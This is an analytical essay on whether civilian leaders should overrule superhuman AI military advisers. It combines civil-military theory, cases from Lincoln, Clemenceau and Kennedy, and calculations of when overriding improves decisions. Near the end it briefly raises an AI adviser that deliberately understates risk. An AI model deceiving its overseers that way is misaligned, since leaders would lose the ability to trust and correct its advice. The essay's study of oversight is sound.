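# Whether civilian overrides help or hurt when military advisers are superhuman

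## What does it mean for a civilian leader to overrule a superhuman military adviser?

Civilian control of the military is the principle that soldiers in a democracy answer to elected politicians. In the United States, the president commands the armed forces. Generals, who usually know far more about war than the president does, give advice and then carry out the president's decision even when they disagree with it. Histories of wartime leadership credit the most successful democratic leaders with constantly challenging their generals. But studies of forecasting, and of games such as chess, suggest that a person who overrules a more accurate adviser usually makes the decision worse. These two findings seldom conflicted when the advisers were human, because it was rarely clear that the general was the better judge. If an AI system gave better military advice than any general, the findings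 would conflict, and leaders would have to choose which one to follow.

### Two views of civilian control

Politicians and officers have long disagreed about how far civilian control should reach during a war. The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the classic answer, which he called objective control, in his 1957 book *The Soldier and the State*. Classics of Strategy's guide to the book describes objective control as a bargain. Civilians let the officer corps run military affairs by its own professional standards, and in return officers stay out of politics and serve whichever government legitimately holds power. Soldiers make the tactical and operational decisions (how to fight battles and campaigns), while civilians decide policy and grand strategy. On this account, a politician who meddles in military decisions risks a bad battle plan and also erodes the professionalism that keeps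 the army obedient.

Eliot Cohen, a professor of strategic studies, uses the term "normal theory" for the view that civilian leaders should leave the conduct of war to their commanders. He thinks it describes almost no war that a democracy has won. Complaints about civilian interference are old. Cohen (2002), in *Supreme Command in the 21st Century*, cites a Roman general who, leaving for Macedonia, told his critics at home not to steer the ship from on shore. But Cohen admires Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, who "prodded, nagged, bullied, questioned, and harassed" their commanders throughout their wars. They wanted blunt disagreement in private and obedience afterwards. Cohen calls this the unequal dialogue, a continuous, candid argument between statesmen and generals in which the statesman has the final word.

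People who cite Cohen in favour of overruling generals tend to omit his observation that the same leaders "rarely issued direct orders or overruled them". *Supreme Command*, a later essay on his book in the Claremont Review of Books, also reads him as saying that a politician who tries to dictate military action is almost always being foolish, but may ask questions about any part of military activity. So these leaders mostly questioned their generals, who took the questions seriously because the leaders could overrule them.

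Cohen gives several reasons why the argument must continue throughout a war. Small technical matters can be political. Churchill presided over a decision on whether to speed up Atlantic convoys by two knots. This would make the ships in the faster convoys safer but expose the ships too slow to join them. Britain's survival depended on those cargoes, so the choice of which risk to run was political. Professionals also contradict each other, and someone has to choose, as Clemenceau did between his two senior generals. Finally, officers who rise in peacetime may be useless in war, and a politician can find this out only by arguing with them at length.

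The two camps draw opposite lessons from the same wars. Supporters of the normal theory argue that Vietnam shows the harm of letting the White House pick bombing targets, and that the Gulf War of 1991 shows the benefit of leaving generals alone. Cohen replies that President Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, picked targets but never questioned the assumptions behind the army's search-and-destroy operations. Both views remain influential. Classics of Strategy's *Civil-Military Relations* quotes Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief, as saying "It's an Eliot Cohen world", while Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025) criticizes Huntington's continuing influence on how officers think.

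Cohen assumes that generals offer fallible opinions, which an intelligent amateur can test. Ben-Gurion said outright that technical experts should advise but people with an open mind and common sense should decide, and that any normal man has some of both. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books thought Cohen had drawn the wrong lesson from his own cases. The reviewer argued that Lincoln intervened because he was a better strategist than his generals, and that he would probably have left abler ones alone. In the reviewer's view, it mattered that the decision was correct, not whether a civilian or a soldier made it.

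That objection seems largely right about overruling. It is weaker against questioning, because a leader who knows less than his general can still expose an assumption the general didn't realize he was making.

### When advice stops being mere opinion

The military historian Antulio Echevarria saw early that software might undermine the assumption. Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, starts from the same premise as Cohen, that military advice is at best "seasoned opinion". His example is General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, who told the Senate in 2003 that stabilising Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, dismissed the figure as "wildly off the mark". They could do so because Shinseki had only his experience to set against their confidence. (Echevarria judges the two civilians egregiously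 wrong, though he notes research suggesting that Shinseki was not right either.)

Suppose instead that the general arrives with an analysis of past campaigns, wargames and simulations by a system that has predicted well in the past. The system need not be flawless. Echevarria points to West Point's football team, which follows its analytics when deciding whether to gamble on fourth down. Those gambles succeeded 85.7 percent of the time in 2018 and 66.7 percent in 2019. The public will come to believe in such software if it consistently beats human judgment.

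Overruling a superhuman military adviser would be dangerous for a politician. Americans already trust their officers more than their elected leaders. A president who rejects the analysis and loses will carry the blame alone, and Echevarria notes that Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz both eventually lost their posts. Leaders would therefore keep the legal authority to override the military but be "unwilling to risk doing so", which Echevarria calls de facto military supremacy. He doubts that politicians could escape it by buying rival analytics, since the additional analysis may well support the generals.

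Echevarria says he is speculating, and his evidence is mostly analogy. The political scientist Risa Brooks, in War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, thinks civilians might react in the opposite way. She recalls a move by AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, so strange that its human opponent left the room to think about it. She suggests that civilians might simply discount military advice that baffling. How civilians react probably depends on how much of the system's record they have seen for themselves.

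Echevarria's argument also has a gap, because he describes how overruling the analysis would hurt the leader but not how it would affect the country. The leader's fear of contradicting the analysis may save lives if it really is better than his judgment, but the same fear removes a check that people need if they merely believe it is better. Echevarria partly recognizes this, since he ends by asking whether the military should have some veto over policy after all.

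### Questioning, veto and substitution

"Overruling" is a loose word for several different acts. A leader overrides an adviser when he decides to do something other than what the adviser recommended. Suppose an adviser recommends bombing an enemy air base tomorrow night. If the leader asks what the plan assumes about the enemy's response and then approves it, he has questioned the advice but followed it, so there is no override. If he forbids the raid and orders nothing in its place, the override is a veto. If he orders a plan of his own instead, it is a substitution, as when Kennedy chose a naval blockade of Cuba in 1962 over the air strikes his chiefs wanted.

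In practice, a veto can become a substitution. Weigley (1999), a military historian, recounts that General George Marshall deeply disagreed with President Franklin Roosevelt over the long postponement of the Allied invasion across the English Channel, but faithfully carried out Roosevelt's decisions. Postponement alone would have been a veto, but Roosevelt sent the troops to North Africa in 1942, which made it a substitution.

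A leader can override the adviser by vetoing its plan or by substituting his own. To veto well, he has to judge that the recommended plan is worse than whatever will happen without it. To substitute well, he has to come up with a better plan than the adviser's, which is much harder when the adviser is better at planning. A veto has risks too, because waiting is also a plan and the enemy may benefit from the delay.

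None of this affects the leader's authority. Elected civilians have what the political scientist Peter Feaver calls a "right to be wrong", whether or not overruling the adviser leads to better results.

### Superhuman at what?

A military adviser is superhuman here if its recommendations lead to better results, by the leader's own aims, than those of the best human advisers. It need not be conscious, good at anything else, or able to explain itself. It can also make mistakes. If the best generals choose well in 60 cases out of 100 and a machine does so in 70, the machine is superhuman but still wrong in 30. Because results are judged by the leader's aims, a system does not qualify if it recommends a massacre the leader would never accept because that is the quickest way to win. An adviser could also be superhuman without anyone being able to tell.

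Recent changes in official American usage have made the term less clear. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and in November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, adds that the change does not mark a new technical milestone.

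An adviser may also be superhuman at one level of war and mediocre at another. Tactical advice is about how to fight a single engagement, including which target to hit, with what, and from where. Operational advice is about how to run a campaign, including the order of battles and how to supply them. Strategic advice is about whether the campaign serves the purpose of the war, or whether to fight at all. A system that picks targets better than any officer may have no useful advice on whether bombing will make the enemy accept terms.

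These levels match the line Huntington drew between soldiers' business and politicians'. But tactical decisions can also require value judgments, which makes it hard to leave the lower levels to the machine and keep only the top one for people. In the case of Churchill's convoys, a perfect tactical adviser could have calculated how many ships each extra knot would save and how many it would lose. It could not have decided whose crews should bear the danger unless somebody had first specified how much weight to give each crew's safety.

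### What AI does in military staffs in late 2026

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened the GenAI.mil portal in December 2025 to give its staff access to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. Grok and ChatGPT joined it at the end of August 2026, with ChatGPT meant for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). By September, according to officials, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Within days, Graham (2026) reported a higher count in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and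 top-secret networks.

Most of that is office work, but Agent Network, which the department launched in 2026, comes closer to military advice. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". It also says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. According to a CDAO project list, the network is intended to run "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). CDAO planned to start more narrowly, deploying initial targeting agents within the first year.

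The department is advertising speed here, which is different from better judgment. Air Force tests of AI planners come closer to comparing them with human staffs, but only on limited tasks. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that the US Army has tried generative AI in planning and command exercises for several years, and that its true effect on human judgment remains "unexplored".

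The stated limit on Agent Network leaves a good deal open. A commander who picks from a list of options overrides the system only if it recommended a different one. But software drew up that list, using intelligence that software sifted. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by researchers at the National Defense University, argues that AI is already shifting authority over decisions in this way, because commanders increasingly learn about the war through it. A leader can veto any option on the list, but he would have to think of any missing option himself.

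### The puzzle

If a system clearly outperformed the best generals at every level, part of Cohen's case for the unequal dialogue would still hold. War would still be political, and someone would still have to decide what it was for and which losses were bearable. The rest of his case is about the failings of generals. They contradicted one another, so politicians had to choose between them, and some were unfit for command, so politicians had to identify them. A leader who overruled such generals was often correcting judgment no better than his own, and sometimes worse.

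The case for overriding generals developed when advisers were not clearly better than the leaders they advised. A superhuman adviser changes the odds that a leader who disagrees is right. His disagreement might mean that he has spotted an error, as Lincoln sometimes had. It might equally mean that he has failed to follow a better argument than he could have made, and the two could feel exactly alike to him.

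## When were civilians right to overrule their generals?

People who think civilians should overrule their generals usually cite Lincoln, Clemenceau or Kennedy. All three disagreed with senior soldiers about whether or how to fight. But Lincoln yielded to his generals more often than his reputation suggests, and one of his firmest orders was probably a mistake.

### Lincoln and his generals

Lincoln had captained a militia unit that saw no action in 1832, and he learned strategy from books while in office. Smithsonian magazine's *Lincoln as Commander in Chief* describes how he soon began arguing with professional soldiers. By December 1861, General George McClellan had commanded the Army of the Potomac, the main Union army in the east, for more than four months and had done little except drill it. Lincoln proposed a feigned frontal attack on the Confederate army near Manassas, 25 miles from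 Washington, while other troops moved round its flank to cut its railway. McClellan wanted to land much farther south. Lincoln asked why, since that would take longer and push the enemy back towards its base at Richmond. McClellan dismissed the questions, his division commanders backed him by eight votes to four, and Lincoln let him go ahead.

Lincoln seems to have had the better plan, but he did not overrule McClellan. The Confederate commander, Joseph Johnston, feared Lincoln's plan more than any other move. By April 1862 McClellan was on the Virginia peninsula with 70,000 men, facing a line held by fewer than 17,000, and he settled down to a siege. Lincoln telegraphed that McClellan had better break the line at once. McClellan told his wife he had been tempted to reply that the president should come and do it himself.

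In the west, Lincoln wanted to attack on several fronts at once. General Henry Halleck thought this unsound, because armies spread around the outside of an arc have to march a long way to help one another, while the enemy can shift troops quickly across the middle. He wrote to Lincoln in January 1862 that such operations failed "in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred". On 13 January, Lincoln wrote to General Don Carlos Buell, with a copy to Halleck, that the Union had more men and so could threaten two places at the same time with superior forces. If the Confederates weakened one place to strengthen the other, he argued, the Union should take the weakened one.

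Lincoln's argument was good, and Halleck had already partly conceded it. A week earlier, he had written to Buell that his rule had an exception when each of the outer columns outnumbered the enemy. Lincoln was right about the principle, but Halleck knew he had no such column. He put the Confederates at Columbus, Kentucky, at about 22,000 and thought he could send perhaps 10,000 men against them. Lincoln told Buell that he was offering views, not orders, and would blame Buell for following them against his own clear judgment. Lincoln did not have a general who would carry out the strategy until 1864, when Ulysses Grant took command of all the Union armies.

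Lincoln's quarrels over Robert E. Lee's army were more fundamental, because some of his generals had misunderstood what the war was for. After the battle of Gettysburg in July 1863, General George Meade called on his troops to drive the invader "from our soil". Lincoln was appalled. "The whole country is our soil," he said. Meade could clear Pennsylvania by letting Lee retreat, but to restore the Union he had to destroy Lee's army or fight it again later. Lincoln had already rejected General Joseph Hooker's proposal to march on Richmond while Lee moved north, and in a telegram to him of 10 June 1863 had called Lee's army "your true objective point".

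Lincoln pressed Meade to attack before Lee could cross the Potomac, but Lee got away. Lincoln wrote Meade a bitter letter that he never sent, and he never stopped believing that Meade had missed a chance. Emerging Civil War's *Halleck and Meade in the Days After Gettysburg* (2022) is more sympathetic to Meade. He had been protecting Washington and Baltimore, and he first heard on 7 July, when his army was in poor shape, that he was expected to destroy Lee's. Nobody can know whether the attack would have worked.

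By September Lincoln was more careful. When Meade wanted to know whether the government thought he should advance, Lincoln wrote to Halleck on 19 September 1863 and declined to "order or even advise" it, because he knew too little of the particulars. Meade had over 90,000 men and Lee about 60,000. Lincoln reasoned that if 60,000 men on the defensive could hold off 90,000, then 40,000 Union troops should be able to hold off Lee's 60,000, which would free 50,000 for use elsewhere. He could see this without knowing the ground, because the advantage of defence, which the generals gave as their reason for standing still, worked for both sides.

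Lincoln's worst intervention was a direct order. In May 1862 General Irvin McDowell was preparing to march on Richmond from the north when Stonewall Jackson's Confederates attacked in the Shenandoah Valley, to the west. On 24 May Lincoln telegraphed McDowell to set aside the march on Richmond and send 20,000 men to capture Jackson's force. McDowell obeyed, but replied that evening, "I shall gain nothing for you there, and shall lose much for you here." He expected his men to take a week or ten days to reach the valley, by which time the enemy would have gone.

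Jackson slipped between the converging Union forces on 1 June, eight days after Lincoln's order. American Battlefield Trust's *Stonewall Marches Through the Shenandoah* says he escaped "by the narrowest of margins", so the trap was less hopeless than McDowell had thought. But according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Battle of McDowell (or Sitlington's Hill)*, Jackson was in the valley to stop McDowell from reinforcing McClellan, and Lincoln's order had that effect. Lincoln also feared for Washington, and a president may reasonably give more weight to losing the capital than a general would. Lincoln misjudged the roads, forage and marching times, which McDowell knew better.

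Five times in the war Lincoln tried to get his commanders to cut off a Confederate force that had come north, and each time it escaped. Smithsonian magazine blames slow generals, perhaps rightly, but also concedes that Lincoln probably underestimated the difficulty of moving large armies. Five failures under different generals suggest that the manoeuvre was harder than he thought.

Lincoln did better when he overrode a general on politics. Early in the war General John C. Frémont, commanding in Missouri, issued an order freeing the slaves of Confederate supporters there. Lincoln revoked it because he thought it would drive Kentucky out of the Union, and he thought that to lose Kentucky was "nearly the same as to lose the whole game". Frémont was thinking about Missouri, but Lincoln had to consider the order's effect on all the border states. Lincoln decided on emancipation himself in July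 1862, when he judged that the politics had changed.

### Clemenceau between Foch and Pétain

Clemenceau became premier of France in November 1917, when the army was mutinous and the public defeatist. Parker (2002) notes in *Fighting Men*, a review of Cohen's book, that Clemenceau spent about one day a week at the front, talking to men in the trenches as well as generals in their châteaux. The visits let him judge morale and the officers without relying on what headquarters chose to report.

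He needed that knowledge because his two leading soldiers disagreed. Ferdinand Foch believed in attacking, while Philippe Pétain preferred to save men and wait. Neither had been reliably right. Blachon (2000) recounts in *Les divergences en matière de stratégie au sein du Haut commandement français* how the French lost 118,000 men in the offensive that Foch planned in Artois in the spring of 1915, and in most places gained a few metres. Pétain commanded the only corps to reach its objectives, and he concluded that the war had become one of attrition.

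In 1918 Pétain was right again, about defence in depth, which meant holding the front line thinly and fighting farther back. General Denis Duchêne despised the idea and did not apply it on the Aisne, and the German spring offensive ended his career, according to an online *Who's Who* of the war. But from July, when the Allies could attack again, Foch's instincts suited the war better. A premier who always followed one of the two men would sometimes have been wrong.

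Clemenceau's clearest wartime override came at Doullens on 26 March 1918. Five days earlier, the Germans had attacked where the French and British armies met. The two commanders-in-chief could not agree on a joint response, and Pétain wanted to cover Paris, which risked opening a gap between the allies. Theatrum Belli's *Foch premier SACEUR en 1918* describes how Clemenceau and the British government therefore imposed Foch on both commanders and told him to coordinate their armies. Clemenceau backed one general against another rather than imposing a battle plan of his own. Whether to put the capital or the alliance first was as much a political question as a military one.

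After the armistice, Clemenceau overruled Foch as well. Foch demanded that France occupy the German land west of the Rhine, but Clemenceau put good relations with France's allies first. Foch appealed to the president of the Republic, stirred up a press campaign and threatened to resign, then backed down when Clemenceau made it clear that he would accept the resignation. Foch called the resulting peace "an armistice for twenty years", and a critic of Cohen in the Claremont Review of Books thinks events proved him exactly right. That does not show that France could have held the Rhineland without allied support. Still, this was the clearest override of Clemenceau's career, and it makes overriding look unwise.

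An earlier French government had made a similar choice. Before the war, General Joseph Joffre wanted the French army to enter Belgium first, but Blachon explains that ministers refused for the sake of the alliance with Britain. The plan Joffre adopted instead failed within four days in August 1914, so the ministers were wrong to refuse if judged by the battle alone. But their refusal was probably right for the war as a whole, because a French invasion of Belgium might have kept Britain out, and it is hard to see how France would have survived without British help.

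### Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. On 19 October Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who had agreed that morning to recommend a massive air strike without warning. They were divided about whether to invade afterwards, and their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, resisted the idea. Kennedy taped the meeting, and *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) includes a transcript. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force told Kennedy that a blockade would lead "right into war" and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich".

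Kennedy answered that if he bombed Cuba, the Soviets would have "a clear line to take Berlin", and he would have only nuclear weapons to reply with. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and American troops could not have held it against a Soviet attack. LeMay expected no reprisal if the United States stood firm, but Kennedy did not believe that Soviet leaders could let him "kill a lot of Russians and not do anything".

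Kennedy and the Chiefs both considered the risk to Berlin, but they forecast it differently. The Chiefs believed that weakness in Cuba would invite Soviet pressure on Berlin, so the disagreement doesn't show that Kennedy took a wider view than they did, as people often claim.

They also differed about what bombing could achieve. LeMay thought the Air Force could "guarantee hitting" the missiles. At the National Security Council the next day, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that a strike would destroy two-thirds of them at best, and that the planned 800 sorties would kill several thousand Russians, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). Kennedy had a recent reason to doubt military promises. Three weeks earlier, while waiting for troops to reach a riot at the University of Mississippi, he had complained on tape about the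 army's boasts of "split-second timing".

Civilians were on both sides of the argument. The president's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, supported the air strike, and the Treasury secretary and the director of the CIA supported slightly different versions of it. Kennedy chose the blockade but told the armed forces to be ready to bomb the missile sites within days. He also said he would be willing to take American missiles out of Turkey and Italy if the Soviets raised the matter.

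On 27 October the Chiefs urged Kennedy to attack Cuba within 36 hours, with 1,080 sorties on the first day and an invasion to follow. That evening his brother Robert privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey would be gone within months, provided that Moscow kept the promise secret. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. Kennedy had been comparing an air strike with a blockade combined with a trade, while the Chiefs had compared it only with a blockade.

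When they gave that advice, the Chiefs accepted a CIA estimate that the nuclear warheads had not yet reached Cuba. According to an account in Time, Americans learned only thirty years later that 162 warheads were already there and that Fidel Castro had recommended using nuclear weapons if the United States invaded. Some of the warheads were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have fired at a landing force. McNamara had estimated that 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel were on the island, but there were over 40,000.

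Kennedy did not know about the warheads either, so he was less prescient than all this suggests. He may simply have been cautious in a crisis where boldness happened to be dangerous. His forecasts were no better than LeMay's. LeMay predicted that the blockade would lead to war, and Kennedy expected it to bring a Soviet reprisal, possibly against Berlin, but neither happened. Caution had failed badly in 1938, which was LeMay's point about Munich. Waiting was also risky in 1962, because more missiles became ready to fire as the days passed, and American intelligence expected about fifty to be ready by mid-December.

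Kennedy's decision still showed some skill. He did not trust his information, so it made sense to start with a blockade, which left him able to bomb later, rather than a bombing he could not take back. An essay in Time describes him as reasoning that possibilities had to be treated as probabilities. The CIA's director had admitted on 20 October that nobody knew whether the warheads had arrived, but Kennedy could still see how much an invasion would risk if they had. This looks like good reasoning under uncertainty, though it is one case, and the result also depended on Khrushchev's willingness to back down.

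### What a better adviser would change

Much of Lincoln's advantage over his generals was better military judgment, and a superhuman adviser would remove that advantage. With such an adviser, Lincoln would not have had to point out the exception to Halleck's rule, or explain that 70,000 men could probably break a line of 17,000. Clemenceau would not have had to settle disputes between Foch and Pétain if one adviser had been reliably better than both. A president would also not have to correct for an air force's faith in bombing, unless the people who built the adviser shared that faith.

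How much a leader's wider view would still matter depends on what the adviser is good at. A system that was superhuman only at tactics could repeat Frémont's mistake of ignoring Kentucky's reaction. One that was superhuman at strategy would predict Kentucky's reaction better than Lincoln could, and the Soviets' better than Kennedy could. Kennedy and LeMay disagreed mostly about what the Soviets would do, so a better forecaster could have settled much of their argument.

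Civilians and superhuman advisers could still disagree about aims. Suppose Lincoln had asked such an adviser in July 1863 how to drive Lee's army from northern soil with the least loss. It might well have recommended letting Lee cross the Potomac, which would have been sound advice for that aim. Lincoln would still have been right to reject it, because he wanted to restore the Union, but he could have corrected the aim and asked again instead of devising his own battle plan. Even then, civilians would have to make some choices themselves, because no forecast can determine how much risk of nuclear war is worth accepting to defend West Berlin.

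Information would remain a reason to overrule a superhuman adviser only while the leader knew something the adviser did not. Kennedy knew that he was willing to give up the Jupiter missiles, and an adviser who did not know this would have been comparing the wrong options. Kennedy could have removed that advantage by telling the adviser.

### Cohen's choice of cases

Cohen built his argument on four leaders who had won. (Kennedy is not one of them, but people cite him for the same reason.) Even if leaders who constantly challenge their generals lost half their wars, a book about four of the winners would look much the same as if the method nearly always worked.

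Cohen acknowledges that he is studying exceptional people, the occasional "great statesmen" whose skill in war exceeds that of ordinary politicians. He grants that they make mistakes, but replies that generals do too, and that generals' mistakes compound if nobody challenges them. He contrasts these statesmen with the civilians in charge during Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991, who he thinks failed to challenge their generals properly. Neither war is a clean comparison. The Gulf War achieved its stated aim quickly. In Vietnam, the Joint Chiefs advised in 1965 that the United States could attack the North massively with little risk of Chinese or Soviet intervention, but civilians kept the war limited, so nobody tested that advice. Cohen thinks the Chiefs had little evidence for it, while his critic in the Claremont Review of Books thinks they were "absolutely correct".

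Iraq was a harder test of Cohen's theory. Donald Rumsfeld pushed his commanders to invade in 2003 with a ground force about two-fifths the size of the one used in 1991. Cohen wrote in 2003 that the planning had followed the unequal dialogue and that "Rumsfeld won his war". By 2005, with the occupation going badly, he had come to regret that praise and admitted that he had not foreseen how incompetently the government would run the occupation. A later and friendlier essay in the Claremont Review of Books suggests that under Cohen's model the president or Rumsfeld should have asked about the occupation beforehand. That is a fair reading of the model, but it also makes the model hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failed intervention on a leader who asked the wrong questions. The essay also counts the troop surge of 2007 as support for Cohen. President Bush ordered the surge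 against much opposition in the Pentagon, and Cohen helped to carry it out.

Cohen observed that even the successful cases include few overrides. Parker quotes General Hastings Ismay, secretary to Britain's Chiefs of Staff, as saying that Churchill never overruled his advisers "on a purely military question", although according to Cohen few questions of war are purely military.

Nobody has a proper base rate, which would have to cover all serious disagreements between leaders and generals, including those in which the leader gave way and the general turned out to be right. Lincoln described one such case. In 1863, after Grant got his army below Vicksburg, the Confederate stronghold on the Mississippi, Lincoln thought Grant should go down the river and join another Union force. He feared a mistake when Grant turned north instead, but did not interfere. After the town surrendered, he wrote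 to Grant on 13 July that "you were right and I was wrong". If Lincoln had ordered Grant down the river and Vicksburg had fallen a few months later anyway, historians might now cite the order as an example of his good judgment.

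## When does overruling a better adviser improve the decision?

We can calculate how often a leader would have to be right for overriding to improve decisions, even though we have no count of how often leaders were right when they disagreed with their generals.

### Only disagreements count

Suppose a leader faces a long series of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to bomb an air base. The adviser is right 90 percent of the time and the leader 70 percent. Their errors are independent, so the adviser is no more likely to err on the questions the leader gets wrong. In 100 decisions, on average, both will be right in 63 and both wrong in 3, so in those 66 it makes no difference whom the leader follows. They disagree in the other 34, where the adviser is right 27 times and the leader 7 times.

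A leader who never overrides gets 90 decisions right. If he overrides at every disagreement, he gets 70, as if he had no adviser, and if he tosses a coin at each one, he gets about 80. To beat 90, he needs more than half of his overrides to be right, although he is right in only 7 of the 34 disagreements. Suppose he overrides only when he feels strongly, and he feels strongly in 6 of those 7 cases. He then beats 90 only if he feels strongly in at most 5 of the 27 cases where he is wrong, since with 6 he gets exactly 90.

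The result holds even if the leader's and adviser's errors are not independent. The adviser is right 20 more times than the leader in every hundred decisions, and that whole gap must come from disagreements, because when the two agree they are both right or both wrong. Even if the leader were right every time the adviser was wrong, he would be right in only 10 of 40 disagreements.

Real disagreements can be less lopsided. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People and AI systems disagreed in about 33 percent of cases, made up of 21 percent where the AI was right and 13 percent where it was wrong.

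Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, put the same accounting into a formula. They call an override a rescue if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and a regression if it does the reverse. Then:

change in accuracy = override rate × (rescue rate − regression rate)

When there are two options, a leader who overrides the adviser in 10 percent of decisions, and is right in 60 percent of those overrides, raises the share of correct decisions by 0.10 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 2 percentage points. When there are more than two, a leader may correctly reject the adviser's bad plan but gain nothing because his own plan is also bad.

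Ma and Zhang tested overriding on 150 competition mathematics questions, using three AI models of different strengths. One model could overrule another's answer only if enough of its own eight attempts agreed on a different answer. When the threshold was five or six matching attempts, weaker models introduced more errors than they fixed in stronger models' answers. When it was seven or eight, they fixed slightly more than they introduced, but they overrode so rarely that the gain could easily have been chance. No pairing clearly beat the stronger model on its own.

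### When a person and an AI beat the AI alone

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out the general conditions for synergy, their term for final decisions that are more accurate than either the human's or the AI's alone. They assume that nobody rejects an answer on which the two agree. Synergy then occurs if and only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the human's view prevails, and the human is wrong in more than half of the cases where the AI's view prevails. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, the first condition is enough because it implies the second.

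This condition is little more than arithmetic, and it doesn't explain how a leader could meet it, but an observer can use it to decide what to measure. Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final answer. They found synergy in three studies, and in all three the clinicians were initially at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the four where the AI was better, the clinicians' final answers were less accurate than the AI's. For example, radiologists reading knee scans kept their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed 440 times, and they were right in 202 of those cases.

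Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts don't fit that explanation very well. In all four studies, clinicians kept their original diagnosis in most disagreements with the AI, and the radiologists did so in 87 percent of them. They overrode the AI often, but in the wrong cases. A more accurate AI also leaves fewer errors to catch, which makes it harder to choose the right cases to override, even for someone who isn't discouraged.

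### The broken leg

A leader has a much better claim to override when he knows something decisive that the adviser does not. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula might predict from a professor's characteristics that he will probably go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. In a military broken-leg case, a leader might have learned through a secret channel that the commander of the enemy air base is about to surrender it.

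Suppose that when the leader really holds such a fact, he is right 80 percent of the time and the adviser only 20 percent. Following his own judgment then gains him an average of 0.6 correct decisions per case. But leaders also believe they hold decisive facts when they don't. The adviser may already know about the secret channel and have good reason to discount it. In those cases the leader is right the usual 70 percent of the time and the adviser 90 percent, so overruling the adviser loses 0.2 correct decisions per case. Acting on such beliefs therefore helps the leader overall only if he has fewer than three false ones for every true one.

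That ratio may be too generous. It assumes that a false belief leaves the leader as accurate as usual, but an enemy who plants a false story is trying to make him less accurate. If the story cuts his accuracy to 30 percent, each false belief loses 0.6, and overruling does more harm than good even before his false beliefs are as common as his true ones.

A leader sometimes knows a decisive fact that the adviser lacks (a "broken leg"), but the existence of such cases does not by itself justify overriding. Campagner and colleagues treat it as a much weaker condition than the one needed for synergy, in which leader and adviser together do better than either alone. A leader can spot several real broken legs and still make decisions worse overall by imagining too many others. Where secrecy allows, he can tell the adviser what he knows and ask again. If a good adviser takes the fact into account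 and gives the same recommendation, the fact was probably less decisive than he thought.

### Unequal stakes

So far every error has counted equally, but errors in war are rarely equally harmful. Suppose that in all 34 disagreements the adviser recommends a raid and the leader wants to veto it. A mistaken raid may start a wider war, so suppose it does ten units of harm and a mistaken veto does one. If the leader vetoes all 34 raids, he prevents 7 mistaken raids, which would have done 70 units of harm, and makes 27 mistaken vetoes, which do 27. He reduces the total harm by 43 units even though about four out of five of his vetoes are wrong.

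A veto is better than acting when the chance that the adviser is wrong, multiplied by the harm of wrongly acting, exceeds the chance that the adviser is right, multiplied by the harm of wrongly holding back. If the odds that the adviser is wrong are 7 to 27, a veto is better once a mistaken raid would do about four times as much harm as a mistaken veto.

The clearest case for a veto is an irreversible act, such as the bombing that Kennedy put off in Cuba, but delay can be irreversible too. If aircraft from the base are going to sink the leader's fleet in the morning, waiting would do more harm than attacking, and the same calculation favours the raid. The argument also doesn't support substituting a different attack, which could start the same wider war.

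A more serious objection is that an adviser that is superhuman by the leader's own aims should already have weighed how bad each mistake would be. If it treats a mistaken raid as ten times worse than a mistaken veto, it will recommend a raid only when the chance of a mistake is below one in eleven. A leader who then vetoes the raid because the stakes are so high has counted the stakes twice. Unequal stakes are a good reason to overrule an adviser that only predicts whether raids will succeed, or one that weighs the two mistakes wrongly. An adviser that deliberately understates the risk is a different problem. The leader can avoid much of the confusion by asking for the probabilities as well as the recommendation.

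### Why confidence cannot settle a disagreement

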